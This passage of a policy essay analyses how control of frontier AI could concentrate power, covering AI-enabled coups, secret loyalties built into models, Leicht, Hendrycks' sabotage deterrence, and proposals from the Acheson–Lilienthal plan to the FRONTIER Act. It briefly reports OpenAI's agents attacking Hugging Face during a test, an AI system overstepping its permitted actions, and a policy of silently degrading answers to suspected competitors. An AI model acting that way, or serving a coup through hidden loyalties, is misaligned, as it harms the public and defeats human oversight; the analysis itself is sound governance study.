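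But the aircraft was testing electronics and had no connection with the bomb. Much of what Wills describes could have come from the Cold War or from older wartime habits. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court during the Civil War, and Franklin Roosevelt ordered the removal of Japanese Americans from the west coast in 1942, three years before the first nuclear test. Courts could also still constrain presidents who controlled the bomb. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Three years later it ordered Richard Nixon, who alone had the authority to launch thousands of nuclear weapons, to hand over his tapes, and he resigned.

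In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues that under the American constitution, Congress has to declare a war and large numbers of citizens have to be willing to fight it. Nuclear weapons remove both requirements, she says, because a president can order an attack alone and a few officers can carry it out. She recalls Nixon's remark that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. Scarry concludes that such weapons are incompatible with government by consent and that countries must dismantle them.

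Scarry is right about nuclear weapons, and the fact that elections continue doesn't refute her, because voters can punish a president for a nuclear war only if they survive it. But her argument concerns the power to kill people, mostly abroad, rather than the power to rule them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and cut his communications, including his link to the nuclear forces. The plotters included the defence minister, whose forces held the world's largest nuclear arsenal. But they also needed to take the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the commanders of the special forces refused to storm it. The coup collapsed within three days.

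### Replacing the people who might refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, that AI could eventually do the work of those special forces, which no warhead could have done. Anyone who wanted to seize power, or to keep it illegally, has needed soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to run ministries and technicians to keep communications working, any of whom could refuse, stall or warn the public. A leader whose AI systems can do the same work needs far fewer of these people.

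Suppose that an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 1,000 people and that each refuses with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

If AI does most of the work and the order needs only ten people, the chance is

(1 − 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 90%

The two cases differ because the leader gives fewer people an opportunity to refuse in one of them, not because the people involved are less brave.

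One refusal seldom stops a coup, so the example exaggerates how well the larger group would protect a country. On average, ten of the 1,000 would refuse, and a determined leader could replace them. The calculation is more realistic for a plan that depends on secrecy, since one person who talks to a journalist can ruin it. People also influence each other's decisions. Soldiers may join comrades who refuse, as whole units have done in past revolutions, or obey after seeing a refuser shot. In both cases, a leader who needs 1,000 people has more to worry about than one who needs ten.

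A thousand copies of one AI model do not restore the protection. They share the same weights and training, so roughly speaking, they all obey or all refuse. If the model's training has a 1% chance of making it refuse a particular order, the chance that no copy refuses is about 99%, however many copies there are. The same uniformity could protect citizens if developers trained a model to refuse unlawful orders reliably, because every copy would then refuse.

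Armed forces have reasons to dislike AI models that can refuse orders, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Such a model could protect citizens by refusing an unlawful order, but it could also get soldiers killed by refusing a lawful one. A government with full control over a model would decide for itself how to train the model's ability to refuse, or whether to remove it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three conditions that would make a coup easier: AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties built in, and exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. A state monopoly creates exclusive access by definition. It does not necessarily create either kind of loyalty, although secrecy would make hidden loyalties harder to find. Their report applies to company executives as well as heads of state, so it is not simply an argument for keeping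 governments away from AI.

The argument is weakest where seizing power takes physical work, since software cannot occupy a parliament and nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI. AI could replace the desk work of repression much sooner. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 people, as well as a large network of informants. Many of those officers opened letters, listened to telephone calls and wrote up files. A government with a capable language model could do most of that with a small staff, and would have fewer disillusioned employees to fear. Surveillance alone does not guarantee that a regime will last, however. East Germany collapsed in spite of its secret police because its leaders were unwilling to order a massacre and Moscow would not rescue them.

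Rapid technological progress might weaken the remaining checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Courts and parliaments would not speed up to match. The paper compares this to living through a century of change at the normal rate while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It also counts a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of AI.

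In Anthropic's case, the appeals court ruled nearly seven months after the Pentagon's formal designation. If technology developed ten times as fast, more than five years' worth of change would happen in that time, and forty years' worth in a president's four-year term. The forecast may be far too high, especially for robots and weapons that people have to build and test. And AI could speed up the work of judges and journalists as well as officials, unless the government had reserved the best systems for itself.

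### Howard's "haves" and "have-nots"

Restrictions on AI also give an advantage to the private organisations they exempt. Howard (2023) argued this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The white paper proposed safety standards for frontier models and suggested that governments might license their development. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

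Howard observes that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to keep the full model from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot with filters. Employees of the company that provides the service still have the full model. They can study its internal workings, retrain it for new purposes and use it to build a better successor, so their lead grows.

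Everyone who wants money or power then needs full access too. In 2023 Howard thought a large company could train its own model for about $100 million. Others would steal one, or look for jobs at the companies that had models and the government departments that gave permission. He wrote that a licensing board with the final say over who could build such models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He called the result a society of "haves" and "have-nots", and warned that there had historically been few peaceful ways to reverse such a difference in power. A few weeks earlier, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had made the general point that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it.

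Howard's "haves" include companies and organised criminals as well as governments, so in his account, unlike in premise 3, restriction leaves the government as one of several unrestricted users. This describes 2026 better, since OpenAI and Britain's AISI could both use GPT-6 Astra without its cyber safeguards. Howard's argument therefore supports the weaker premise that restriction leaves full access to a small group, which probably includes the government.

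Howard's claim that controls would concentrate power is hard to reconcile with his claim that they are futile. He says that people can easily copy weights, and that players of computer games could pool their graphics chips to train models together. If so, nobody could keep exclusive control of the technology for long. He could reply that controls would still restrict people who obey the law. For example, a criminal gang could buy stolen weights while a hospital made do with the filtered service. That would be a real harm, but a different one from rule by a licensing board.

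Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot cause harm, because models do nothing until someone uses them. This was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used the model. One could call the test a form of use, but a rule that applied only to finished products would not have covered it.

Howard's strongest point is that if AI becomes extremely powerful, licensing would leave a small group with a technology that nobody else can match. If it does not, he says, licensing wastes money and protects established companies, which a country can survive. But extremely powerful AI would also make misuse more dangerous. Howard trusts the large majority of well-meaning people to use open models to protect everyone. That might work for computer security, but it works less well where a single attacker is enough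 to cause serious harm.

### Secret tests and control that lasts

Classification can turn a small advantage over outsiders into a lasting one. The NSA already sets its threshold for examining models in secret, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned in 2026 about classified testing. Leicht explains how such secrecy reinforces itself. Once the important findings are classified, only people with security clearances can judge them. The intelligence agencies can then say that nobody else has the knowledge or the secure rooms to do the next piece of work, so they do it themselves and produce more secret findings.

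Suppose a university laboratory finds that a model helps more with hacking than the government says. The agency replies that its own tests show otherwise but that it cannot publish them. The laboratory cannot check this claim, and after a few such exchanges legislators stop inviting it to give evidence. The agency may have been right every time, but the public would have no way to tell.

Officials can use such a position to protect themselves, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. In an internal memorandum of April 1947, it told staff to classify documents about experiments on human beings if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Doctors in the atomic programme had injected patients with plutonium, in most cases without informing them. The documents contained no bomb-making secrets that would explain the instruction. A presidential committee investigated the experiments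 fully only in the 1990s, long after most of the patients had died. The country still had courts, elections and a free press, but they failed to reveal this clear abuse of control for decades.

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published reports on what OpenAI's agents had done. Leicht thinks many people who worry about AI safety would have felt much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency had handled the inquiry. He admits the security case for control is strong, and says only that he would accept considerably more misuse in return for wider access. Companies also have an interest in the arrangement. The government needs the leading developers for its strategic position and the stock market, and the developers need the government's goodwill, so neither has much reason to complain in public.

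Leicht's most distinctive claim is that a government that controls AI can use it to keep that control. Governments failed to contain the printing press, and owning a press did not help a ruler find everyone else's. AI might be different because a government could use its best models to track chips, monitor developers who were catching up and speed up its own research. Leicht thinks this could keep AI from spreading the way useful technologies usually do.

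The effect could grow quickly. Suppose that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every four months, but surveillance and chip controls slow the doubling to every eight months for everyone except the government. If all start level, the government's models will be able to complete tasks eight times as long as anyone else's after two years, and 64 times as long after four.

Nothing like this had happened by 2026. Open-weight models were still close behind, and many of the leading ones came from China, where American officials could not inspect developers. A government seeking a self-entrenching monopoly would therefore need other governments to agree, or the power to coerce them. It would also need AI that is much better at finding hidden projects than at hiding them. Leicht may be right that such control would be stable once a government had it, but the controls of 2026 were far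 from that point.

### Companies, voters and nationalisation

Private companies also concentrate power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares AI to railways, electricity and oil, which changed who could take part in the economy as well as how much it produced. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently make a product's answers worse if a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Users can complain or go elsewhere if they are refused, but they may not notice a subtly worse answer.

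Supporters of nationalisation see this as a reason to put frontier AI under public ownership. Voters can remove a government, but customers and employees have no vote on a company's board. In the United States, the constitutional rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches restrain the government but generally not private companies. Freedom-of-information law likewise applies to federal agencies. Supporters say that if a technology will give somebody enormous power, that power should belong to an institution with a constitution, and the technology's profits should go to the public.

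Opponents of nationalisation reply that it would remove a check without adding a reliable one. A president might want to use a frontier model to watch everyone who attends protests. If a private company owns the model, its executives can refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the dispute reaches the newspapers and the courts. If the state owns it, an official may object and resign, but the president can appoint a replacement. If the company itself wants to spy on protesters, a separate government can search its offices and prosecute its directors, but a government that owns the company would be investigating itself.

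The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating the nuclear power industry, and critics complained that it neglected safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and made a new agency responsible for regulating civilian reactors. A national AI project would create a more serious conflict of interest, because the government would also be the project's most important customer.

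The argument that voters can hold a government to account is strong when they can see what it is doing. It is much weaker for a classified programme, and it never applied to foreigners. The export directive of June 2026 cut off people all over the world, none of whom could vote against the officials who issued it. Elections are also infrequent, and the danger in premise 4 is that a government might use the technology to make them meaningless. Companies answer to fewer people, but a company with several strong rivals can lose its customers in a month. Public ownership looks most attractive if one company has already defeated all its rivals, but nationalising companies that still compete would create the monopoly that supporters of public ownership fear.

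### Protection and sole use

Supporters of state control can also argue that when the state is weak, criminals often hold power instead. Leicht notes that early nation states disarmed the warlords and aristocrats who had used violence for their own ends, and that states have absorbed new military technologies ever since. A government that cannot stop a gang from shutting down hospitals or releasing a disease cannot protect anyone's rights, including the right to criticise the government. On this view, even people who want limited government need one strong enough to restrain others.

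This is a good argument for giving the state capable AI and letting it punish people who attack others, but not for giving it a monopoly on the technology. Police forces enforce the law without a monopoly on cars, computers or even guns. They only need to be stronger than the people they arrest. A government with the best cyber defences could keep order while companies and universities used models as good as its own.

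The argument becomes much stronger if one person with the technology could cause a catastrophe before the police arrived. The state's greater strength would not stop him in time, so the state would have to prevent him from getting the capability at all. Even then, the reasons for excluding private users do not show that the state's own users are safe. The people who died in government experiments or dictators' prisons were under the control of the state, the strongest power in their country.

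### Power over other states

A government can dominate its own citizens without being able to dominate another state. Hendrycks and colleagues consider both kinds of power but worry most about the second. They distinguish a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which one state can overwhelm others by conventional or cyber means but cannot protect itself from their nuclear weapons. An AI cyberweapon that destroyed a rival's power grid might give this limited dominance, since the rival could still retaliate with nuclear missiles.

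To gain a strategic monopoly, the leading state would have to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which would leave them entirely dependent on its goodwill. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. They also regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all military research, so the decisive weapon might be one nobody has thought of yet.

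Hendrycks and colleagues argue against seeking such a monopoly because a rival would have reason to sabotage the project before it is complete. The rival's survival would be at the leader's mercy if the project succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if the leader lost control of its AI. To prevent either outcome, the rival could hack the computers to spoil a training run or attack the data centres. A government that expects this has a reason not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

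As a rough rule, the rival gains from sabotage if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the project would otherwise lead to disaster for the rival, *s* is the chance that the sabotage prevents it, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. For a secret cyberattack, *C* may be small, but *s* may be small too, because the developer can repair the damage and start again from a saved copy. A missile strike does more damage and could start a nuclear war. The rival also has to estimate *p* from outside, without knowing how close the project is to success.

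Hendrycks and colleagues offer two precedents. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both show how far fear of a rising power can go. But in each case a nuclear-armed state would have attacked a country that did not yet have the bomb, whereas in their theory of AI the state that is behind attacks the one that is ahead. The Soviet Union was behind between 1945 and 1949, and it sent spies and built its own bomb instead of attacking Oak Ridge. At the time, it had no practical way to destroy an American factory. A modern rival could attempt sabotage with a computer, so sabotage is more likely now than it was then, though copying the leader may still be more attractive.

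The risk of provoking rivals is therefore a serious reason not to seek a strategic monopoly, even if the standoff proves less reliable than Hendrycks and colleagues hope. But it does much less to protect people from their own government. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and a foreign government that can sabotage a data centre has little reason to care how its owner treats protesters. The threat of sabotage would also give officials new grounds for guarding data centres, vetting engineers and classifying research.

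## Ways to restrict use without giving one government sole control

For a few months in 1946, American officials considered handing their atomic monopoly to an international body that would own the world's uranium mines and enrichment plants. No later attempt to restrict a dual-use technology without leaving it to one government has been as ambitious. Later arrangements required less of governments, which usually let outsiders inspect their work or split authority among several offices.

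### International ownership in 1946

In January 1946 the Secretary of State asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, for a policy on international control of atomic energy. Acheson relied on a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's only physicist and supplied many of its ideas. The State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March.

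The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that a treaty banning atomic bombs would fail if it relied only on inspectors. A government could legally own mines and enrichment plants under such a treaty, so inspectors would have to guess what it meant to do with the uranium. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage every dangerous activity, from mining uranium to producing plutonium. Governments and companies could keep safer work, such as research with isotopes. A country that enriched uranium on its own would then be breaking the agreement, whatever purpose it gave.

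The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have plants too, and perhaps a year to respond before the first bomb was ready.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. The proposal Baruch presented on 14 June kept the Authority but added punishment for violators, and it barred members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape punishment. Acheson's group had left punishment out. It expected the plan to give early warning of violations, but even with a punishment clause, the other powers would then have to decide whether to fight.

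Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and would work out controls later. He also refused to give up the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb work while the United States kept its bombs until the Authority was running. Most United Nations members sided with Washington at the time, so Soviet leaders had reason to expect that the Authority would too. Stalin had also expanded his bomb programme after Hiroshima, and might not have accepted any plan that left him without a bomb. In December a United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and the talks eventually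 lapsed.

Baruch's clause on the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse, but the original report had the same timing problem. The holder of a monopoly wants to give it up as the last step, and everyone else has to trust the holder until then.

An international owner of AI would also find it harder to limit how much each host country could seize. If ten countries split the world's enrichment plants equally, each can seize only a tenth of the capacity, but a country that hosts a copy of an AI model can seize the whole model. Only the number of chips in the building then limits what that country can do with it.

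### CERN and a "CERN for AI"

Twelve European states signed CERN's convention in 1953. Under its terms, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Each member state has one vote in the governing council, however much it pays. Committees of scientists recommend which experiments to run.

CERN's duty to publish probably protects it from capture better than its ban on military work does, because a government that gained control of the laboratory would learn little that its rivals could not read. This openness carries a risk, as the Iraqi engineer's visit showed, but the risk is small because CERN's research is of little use to a weapons programme. CERN does exclude some partners. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the member states jointly decided in the council to let their cooperation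 agreement with Russia expire in November 2024.

Many people have since proposed a "CERN for AI". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the comparison useful mainly for thinking about cost. Accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so European governments pooled their money. He thinks the largest AI training run of 2030 could need a data centre that draws 5 gigawatts and total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. CERN also grew one machine at a time, which let its members judge each stage before they paid for the next.

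A laboratory that studied AI safety could keep most of the convention, because a published method for detecting deceptive models helps every developer, but one that trained frontier models could not publish the weights and still restrict who used them. Belfield would keep the shared cost, drop the openness and exclude China, because he considers the risk of espionage too high. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure laboratory that would have the sole right to develop advanced AI anywhere in the world. It is closer to the Atomic Development Authority than to CERN. Its members would restrain one another, but if they agreed to exploit outsiders, those outsiders would have no published results to fall back on.

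### Inspection

The IAEA has promoted civilian nuclear technology and checked for military use since 1957. Its inspections later became part of a bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept inspections, and they keep their right to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament.

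Each government still decides who may run a reactor on its territory. Inspectors compare the operators' records with their own measurements, and the agency's board of 35 states can report a violation to the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers have vetoes. The agency cannot close a plant, and it needs the host government to let its inspectors in. North Korea expelled them in 2002. Iran suspended cooperation in 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iraq hid its calutrons at undeclared sites, which led governments to draw up stronger inspection rules in 1997.

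Despite these failures, Belfield considers the IAEA remarkably successful, and 178 of the United Nations' 193 members belong to it. He proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that countries follow them and help more countries benefit from AI. Critics of the comparison object that software is intangible, but Belfield answers that training AI depends on hardware, which has fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the main nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

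Inspectors could do some of this work remotely. They could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip were 5,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claims, the round trip would take at least 50 milliseconds longer. Similar challenges to randomly chosen chips could reveal whether they were busy with an undeclared training run. Neither method would expose the data on the chip, so companies might accept them more readily than a visit.

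To persuade countries to join, Belfield would deny advanced chips to any country without certified rules. This would give inspection more force than it has in nuclear policy, but the states that control the chip supply would be enforcing the rule on everyone else, and the United States could hardly cut off its own supply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness, since it restrains countries without nuclear weapons far more than those with them.

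Inspecting training runs also does little to protect citizens from their own government. An inspector could confirm that a government had declared every large training run without learning how its police used the finished model. Inspectors would need usage records to learn that, and those records contain both state secrets and private conversations.

### A joint project led by the United States

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The partners would build one computing cluster, train frontier models on it and share access. If a trial went well, chip-makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it. Private developers could join or use older chips. He compares this with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States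 has first use.

He ranks the allied project against a purely private and a purely national one on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including resistance to what he calls misuse by the AI's deployer, which is closer to abuse of control as this report uses the term. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

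The partners would have less power than the United States. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to inform or consult the others, because it might be outvoted if every partner had an equal vote. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies could complain or leave. Belfield concedes that the project would be "an additional concentration", from perhaps four frontier projects to one, and that it would need strong oversight from Congress and the courts.

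An ally's threat to leave is most useful before a model exists. The Netherlands makes machines that the chip industry cannot do without, and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, so both could delay the next computing cluster. Once the partners have trained a model on American soil, an ally that leaves loses access to the weights. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkish companies were making parts for the aircraft. Congress had similarly shut Britain and Canada out of atomic work in 1946. Allies might negotiate firmer legal guarantees this time, but many of them depend on the United States for their defence.

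### Keys and copies

Allies would have a stronger position if the chips could not run without their consent. Belfield describes "multiparty control", in which chips start a training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic keys. He suggests using it to make smuggled chips useless, but partners could also use it to restrict one another's training runs. The technology is still at the research stage.

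Suppose five governments hold keys. Each has a 20% chance of approving an abusive run and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate one, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance that an abusive run goes ahead | Chance that the partners block a legitimate run |
|---|---|---|
| One government decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any three of the five must approve | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 41% |

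Under these assumptions, a majority rule does better than a single government in both respects. Requiring unanimity almost rules out abuse but blocks two in five legitimate runs, including some the partners may need to defend against an attack. The result depends heavily on the partners deciding independently. If the four allies approve whatever Washington wants, a five-key system gives no more protection than a single key held by Washington.

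A partner with its own copy of the model keeps the capability even if the others expel it, which is a much better safeguard than a promise of access. But each additional copy gives thieves another target. If each site has a 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 23% with five sites. Keys let the partners share control over running the model without making more copies, but they stop protecting anyone if the host government finds a way to run it without the keys.

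### Seven safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, starts from the case in which the United States has already put the development of AGI under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. She proposes seven features to make such a project less dangerous:

1. Channels for reporting dangerous capabilities and dissent
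2. Rules for pausing development
3. A board with binding authority
4. Internal audit and a separate team to estimate risk
5. A division that prepares for international crises
6. A project to develop ways of verifying treaties on AI
7. Limits on how far AI may automate the research

Congress would create the board by law and fill it with civilian technical experts. Before each major step, such as starting a training run or using a new model inside the project, the engineers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the step is acceptably safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse models the appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party. That board can only make recommendations to the Department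 of Energy, whereas hers could refuse permission.

Anyone on a technical team, including junior staff, could also halt a training run at once if they suspected an imminent danger, much as a worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to stop it. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. For less urgent disputes, she suggests a procedure like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which three reviewers, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examine a technical objection. Someone else could present the objection to keep the employee anonymous.

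These measures would help against theft, accidents and a reckless rush to finish, but they offer much less protection against a president who wants to use a model against his opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategic uses to others, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. A model that tracked protesters accurately and never malfunctioned could therefore pass every checkpoint. The concentration of power is outside the scope of her report, although she wants the project to prepare for an internal power grab.

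The offices she would copy are also less protected in practice than in law. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal departments from within, and in June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Members of a board that could stop the president's most important project would be obvious targets for dismissal. The board would last longer if Congress also controlled the project's funding and cut it off when the board lost its members.

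### Dividing power within one country

Leicht expects the American government to take more control of AI whatever critics say, so he concentrates on dividing that control. He wants civilian agencies to keep a role beside the intelligence agencies, Congress to limit the president's power, and people outside government to have some authority of their own.

Published thresholds would help all of them. If the government publishes the capability that triggers a review, a developer can dispute whether its model meets the threshold, and a legislator can ask why officials delayed one company's model but not another's. The June order on early access classified the threshold, which prevents both. Publication also lets a developer stop just short of the threshold, though the government could still keep its test questions secret.

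The main civilian body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Department of Commerce. Leicht thought it was close to being shut down before its technical skill brought it back into favour. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised the centre, which makes it easier for an administration to close. A draft bill of June 2026 would give it a legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Civilian control is only a partial safeguard, since the Secretary of Commerce, a civilian, signed the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.

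A secret court for AI would probably be a weak check on officials unless somebody with access to the evidence argued against the government. America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has reviewed surveillance requests since 1978, usually in secret and with only the government present. By the end of 2012 it had approved more than 33,000 requests and rejected about a dozen. These figures make the court look more lenient than it was, because the government changed or withdrew some weak requests before the court ruled.

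Leicht also wants better protection for whistleblowers, including those at companies that work closely with the military. California's law on frontier AI already protects some employees. A bill in Utah would have let whistleblowers sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He also suggests an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an air crash but cannot regulate airlines. Such an investigator could examine a secret government project without gaining power to decide who uses AI.

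### Independent evaluators and the FRONTIER Act

Leicht favours the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. The newsletter writer amuse explains in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that the strictest duties would fall on companies with revenue above $5 billion that also spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. These companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their safety plans were adequate, even for models they used only internally.

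According to Leicht, if such private evaluators test models better than the National Security Agency does, intelligence officials can no longer claim that only they understand the danger. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, adds that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

Both AI companies and the government could compromise the evaluators' independence. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator will prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The bill has rules on conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would review the market every year. The Department of Commerce would license the evaluators, so a Commerce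 Secretary who disliked an evaluator's findings could threaten its business. The department could not easily do this in secret, but an evaluator might soften its report even without a threat.

Although the bill is meant to spread authority, it would let the executive act first, using emergency powers to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could then appeal, but the courts would have limited scope to review a provisional order unless the company raised a constitutional claim.

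At the start of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act had not become law. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. She wants more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

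The two sponsors also have to agree on how far states may regulate AI. The July version would stop states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's new version would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text. Stricter state laws would raise companies' costs, but they would also keep enforceable rules in place in some states if a president neglected the federal law.

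Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's AI legislation through the House before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to start again under a Democratic majority. Leicht had urged Congress to pass something modest quickly. He feared that legislators who waited for a crisis would panic and give the executive more power, as they did with the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks.

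Some Democrats would put the decision in public hands. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. A framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and have it reapproved every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Voters could see who granted or refused a charter, but a company whose charter was about to expire would be reluctant to offend the majority party.

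### Protection against misuse and abuse of control

The ratings in the table are rough judgements. They assume that each arrangement works as its designers intended.

| Arrangement | Who decides on access | Who can veto or inspect | Protection against misuse | Protection against abuse of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | The Authority | Member states, through the Authority | Strong if every major power joins | Moderate |
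| CERN's convention | Member states and scientific committees | Member states, by vote | Weak, though CERN has little that anyone could misuse | Strong |
| IAEA-style inspection | Each government at home | Inspectors, then the Security Council | Moderate | Weak |
| US-led allied project | The US government | Allies can object or leave | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| Centralised project with seven safety features | The US government | An expert board; any technician can call a short halt | Strong | Weak |
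| FRONTIER Act | Developers, unless the government issues an emergency order | Licensed evaluators and, to a limited extent, courts | Moderate | Moderate |

Preventing misuse and preventing a government monopoly conflict most over who can access the model. Publishing a model keeps any government from having exclusive use of it, but also makes it available to anyone who wants to attack a hospital. Sharing it with a few allies is a compromise, though every extra copy increases the risk of theft.

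Publishing all test results may teach attackers something, but publishing none could let a government exaggerate a danger or hide its own use of a model. Evaluators with security clearances could see the evidence without releasing it, but the officials who grant clearances could also revoke them, as the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's in 1954.

Vetoes protect against abuse but slow the response to emergencies. If a model has started attacking power stations, a government cannot wait for five allies and a court to agree to switch it off. Congress could let officials restrict a model on their own for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, after which the restriction would end unless a court extended it. Officials could still do harm in those two weeks, but they could not turn an emergency order into permanent control without a court's approval.

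Some safeguards against government abuse barely weaken protection against misuse by others. An attacker gains nothing if a ministry has to give reasons for refusing a licence, or if an outside investigator examines how the police used a model. It also does not help an attacker if official users must record what they ask a model to do and let an independent auditor read the records. Governments resist these measures for other reasons, including embarrassment and the wish to act freely. Record-keeping would not stop a determined president, but the people who carried out his orders would know that someone might later find out what they had done.
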